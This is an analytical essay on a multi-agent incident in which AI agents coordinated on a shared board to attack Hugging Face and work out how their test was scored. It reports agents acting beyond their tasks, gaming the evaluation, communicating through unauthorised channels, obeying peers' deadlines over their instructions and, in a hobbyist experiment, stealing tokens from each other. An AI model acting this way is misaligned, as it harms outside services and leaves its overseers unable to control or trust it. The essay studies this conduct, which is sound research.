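In one case the rules worked well. A team had prepared a shared file that only its owner, B, was supposed to write to. The file disappeared and B did not answer. Another member, D, had a copy and checked that it worked, but hesitated to break the rule. D remembered that a third agent, C, had waited for a set time before acting in a similar emergency. D followed this precedent by announcing a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D for taking over.

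In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan, said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, and allowed about 40 seconds for a reply. Nobody answered in time, and the agent treated the silence as consent. If only one other agent had a reason to object, and it checked the board once every ten minutes, it would have had about a 7 per cent chance of seeing the plan before the deadline. This countdown followed the same rule as D's, but the right to object is of little use to agents that don't have time to exercise it.

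Breaking a HOLD carried no fixed penalty. One agent complained on the board that others had "ignored our pause requests", and another found that somebody had changed its files despite its HOLD. But some agents kept to the rules even when they saw others break them, including one that noticed many agents violating a HOLD and decided to keep respecting it.

An agent that broke a HOLD often gained little and could spoil work it wanted to succeed, whereas members of a price cartel gain by cheating. Most of these rules were like the rule to drive on one side of the road, which people follow mainly to avoid collisions. They were weakest when a delay mattered most to an agent, such as when it had only an hour left.

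### Signatures after a case of mistaken identity

Any agent could post under any name. At about 07:00 on July 13, one agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as somebody else and set off an action nobody wanted. Another agent worried that the next impersonation might be deliberate.

Half an hour later, an agent coordinating much of the remaining work published a cryptographic key with its name and began to sign its messages. Others could then check that each message came from whoever had claimed the name. Another 18 agents published keys within about the next two and a quarter hours, and the 19 agents signed 429 messages by the end of the day. One of them planned to sign only important approvals and acknowledgements, where a forgery would do the most harm.

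The signatures did not show which agent had first claimed a name, and they protected only readers that checked them. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed instruction without verifying the signature.

### Why agents joined and shared their work

On July 11 an agent announced progress against Hugging Face, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent.

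| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn how the test was scored | 97 |
| To find a solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain resources that agents could share | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| It had an assignment, or was doing its part of the work | 25 |
| To get its task reset or replaced | 25 |
| To help peers, strengthen the group or return a favour | 21 |

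Nearly all the agents expected to benefit themselves, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. The analyst assigned 367 motive labels, almost four per agent, and so may have applied them generously. The investigators had no time to check the labels. In a separate classification by main motive, about 60 per cent of the agents wanted to understand the scoring and about 30 per cent wanted solutions or records.

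The investigators noticed little free-riding. Economists would expect many purely self-interested agents to free-ride, because they could benefit from messages on an open board without contributing. The investigators did not see agents focus on their own tasks while urging others to do the general work, or try to draw others into their own tasks. Agents did prefer work that would also help them, and a few stayed with their own tasks. Explicit trades were rare. In one, an agent offered to watch over a partner's task in return for the same, and the partner agreed.

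This finding is weaker than it sounds. The investigators ran twelve systematic searches of the transcripts. One was for agents that helped their peers, but none was for free-riding. Posting something it has already found also takes an agent little effort, so even a slight interest in the others would be enough to motivate it. The stronger evidence of concern for the group comes from agents that had something to lose.

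Members could also have defected by informing on the group. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Some agents did refuse to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called what the others were doing "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't."

### Volunteering to fail

The group needed experiments that could make an agent fail its own task. The successor appointed recruiters to find volunteers and told them to look for agents with little of their budget left.

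A simple model shows why that was a sensible place to look. Let p be an agent's chance of passing its own task and r the chance that the experiment ruins it. The experiment has a chance q of producing something useful, which would raise the chance of passing by g for each of n other agents. Let w be the weight that the agent places on another agent's success compared with its own. It should volunteer if its own expected loss is below that weight times the others' total gain:

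$$r\,p\ <\ w\,q\,n\,g$$

Suppose that the experiment is certain to end the volunteer's run, has a 10 per cent chance of producing something useful, and would then raise each of the others' chances by one percentage point. With these invented numbers, the weight w must be at least:

| Volunteer's own chance of passing | 30 others benefit | 300 others benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 0.67 | 0.07 |
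| 15 per cent | 5 | 0.5 |
| 60 per cent | 20 | 2 |

An agent with 300 peers and almost no chance left of passing will volunteer even if it cares about each peer only a fifteenth as much as about itself. An agent with a good chance of passing would have to care about each peer twice as much as about itself to volunteer.

An agent called KAM1196A had promised to run such an experiment, reasoning that it should "obey collective", but then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent urged it to go ahead, with arguments that fit the model closely. The second agent said that KAM1196A had nothing to lose, because it had already seen the answer to its task in a way that would disqualify it, and that the result would save "hundreds". The message ended with "please honor commit".

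KAM1196A hesitated to throw away its remaining budget, but wrote that "continuity and fairness says go" and decided to keep its word. The investigators did not confirm that it carried out the experiment.

The formula leaves out the value of keeping a promise. Suppose KAM1196A had a 2 per cent chance of passing and a weight of 0.05. With 300 peers, the right-hand side is 0.015, less than its loss of 0.02, so it should refuse. If keeping a promise is worth another 0.01 to it, it should agree. Unlike GRATE*'s agents, KAM1196A had no joint commitment built into it, but its partner could still remind it of what it had said.

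Unlike the agents that gave in, Agent 49903 called off its experiment. It had proposed a different kind of experiment and prepared one itself, but shortly before finishing its task it estimated that the experiment would make a difference in less than 5 per cent of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20 per cent of spoiling the agent's own result. By then the group had good evidence on the question, so another volunteer would have added less.

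A failed experiment could also be useful. One agent agreed to a risky test, promised to report back and was never heard from again. Within minutes, other agents warned everyone not to repeat the test.

The calculations were wrong because many agents believed that a check of how they had obtained their answers would disqualify them, and OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. A volunteer that put its chance at 2 per cent might therefore have been giving up a nearly certain pass. Volunteering could not have improved the others' scores either, because there was no check for them to get past.

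### What held the group together

Shared interest explains much of the cooperation. The agents had different tasks but faced the same obstacle, so a general solution found by one would have helped them all. Unlike the purchasing agents' 100 dollars, information does not run out when others use it, so a hundredth member of the board took nothing from the other 99. No subgroup could do better by leaving, and the agents had no shares to dispute.

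Being copies of one model would not have been enough on its own to make the agents cooperate. Anthropic's coding agents were also copies of one model, but they fought because their orders conflicted. Shared interest alone cannot explain the volunteers either, because they expected to be gone before anyone could use their results.

Poor prospects help to explain which agents volunteered. Recruiters looked for agents that were almost out of time or thought they were disqualified, and one such agent concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But having nothing to lose doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to volunteer. The volunteers must also have given some weight to the other agents' success or been inclined to do as they were asked.

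OpenAI believes that training caused this behaviour. It trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official messaging tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised other ways to communicate, and training then rewarded this. Over one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but its more serious forms became more common. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the incident, found that agents contacted others much more often when their instructions said that they had been trained to collaborate. The paper rightly calls this evidence crude, because telling an agent that it has had such training is not the same as training it.

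Training may have made the agents care about their peers or made them obedient, and the evidence is mixed. Agent 49903 weighed the benefit against the risk and declined, as a calculating agent would. Other agents ran similar experiments on July 9, before the successor had appointed anyone to recruit them. But KAM1196A wrote about obeying, and another agent that had doubts about an unauthorised action went ahead after a peer posted GO with a six-minute deadline.

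Requests also mattered in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), which gave pairs of agents separate tasks and told each agent only its own results. In one set of tests with three models, the agents still did each other favours, and the other agent had asked for between 78 and 81 per cent of them. OpenAI now wants to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. That should reduce obedience, but it may have less effect on agents that help without being asked.

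Imitation is harder to isolate. One agent admitted that the attack was outside its task but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The jump in participation on July 11 also looks like imitation, but it followed news of real progress, which would have attracted agents even if they had not known how many others were joining. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show agents the same news with and without evidence that others were joining. Anderson adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways around their tasks, so their peers' behaviour may have served more as an excuse than as the source of the idea.

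The clearest evidence of imitation comes from personal mailboxes, which were harmless. On July 9 an agent set one up on the board, and nobody used it. Five hours later another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and its mailbox slowly filled. A third agent then looked at a mailbox of this kind, copied it and eventually received 124 entries.

The best explanation on this evidence is that agents joined because they had a shared interest, and that particular agents volunteered because they had poor prospects. Their willingness to help at all most likely came from training, but only OpenAI could test this properly. Even OpenAI's researchers no longer have access to the research model that most of the agents ran on.

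### Smaller groups

Outside researchers have reproduced the beginning of the incident. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), one line in a configuration file mentioning a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) compared 13 models with and without such a board. It predicted that agents would ask others for more information when they had little of their own, which fits the behavior of the stuck agents at OpenAI.

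*The agents, they just want to talk*, by the hobbyist snats, describes experiments with five agents that ran on GPT-5.6 and were told to live as long as possible. Each needed tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, and had to stop when its supply ran out. In the first experiment, each agent started with 5,000 tokens and could take more from a common pool of 2,000, which was refilled from time to time. The first agents to notice the pool raced to empty it, but later the agents left each other notes and tried to collaborate.

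In the second experiment, each agent had only 2,000 tokens and had to sign its messages in a single shared file. The agents again emptied the pool. They then discovered that they could take tokens from each other, and one took 1,750 from another while the agents discussed whom to steal from next. snats changed several things at once and ran the experiments only a few times, so the signatures may have had nothing to do with the stealing. But these agents stole from each other even though they found each other and talked as readily as those on OpenAI's board. Taking a token deprived the other agents of it, whereas reading a message on OpenAI's board left it there for the next reader.
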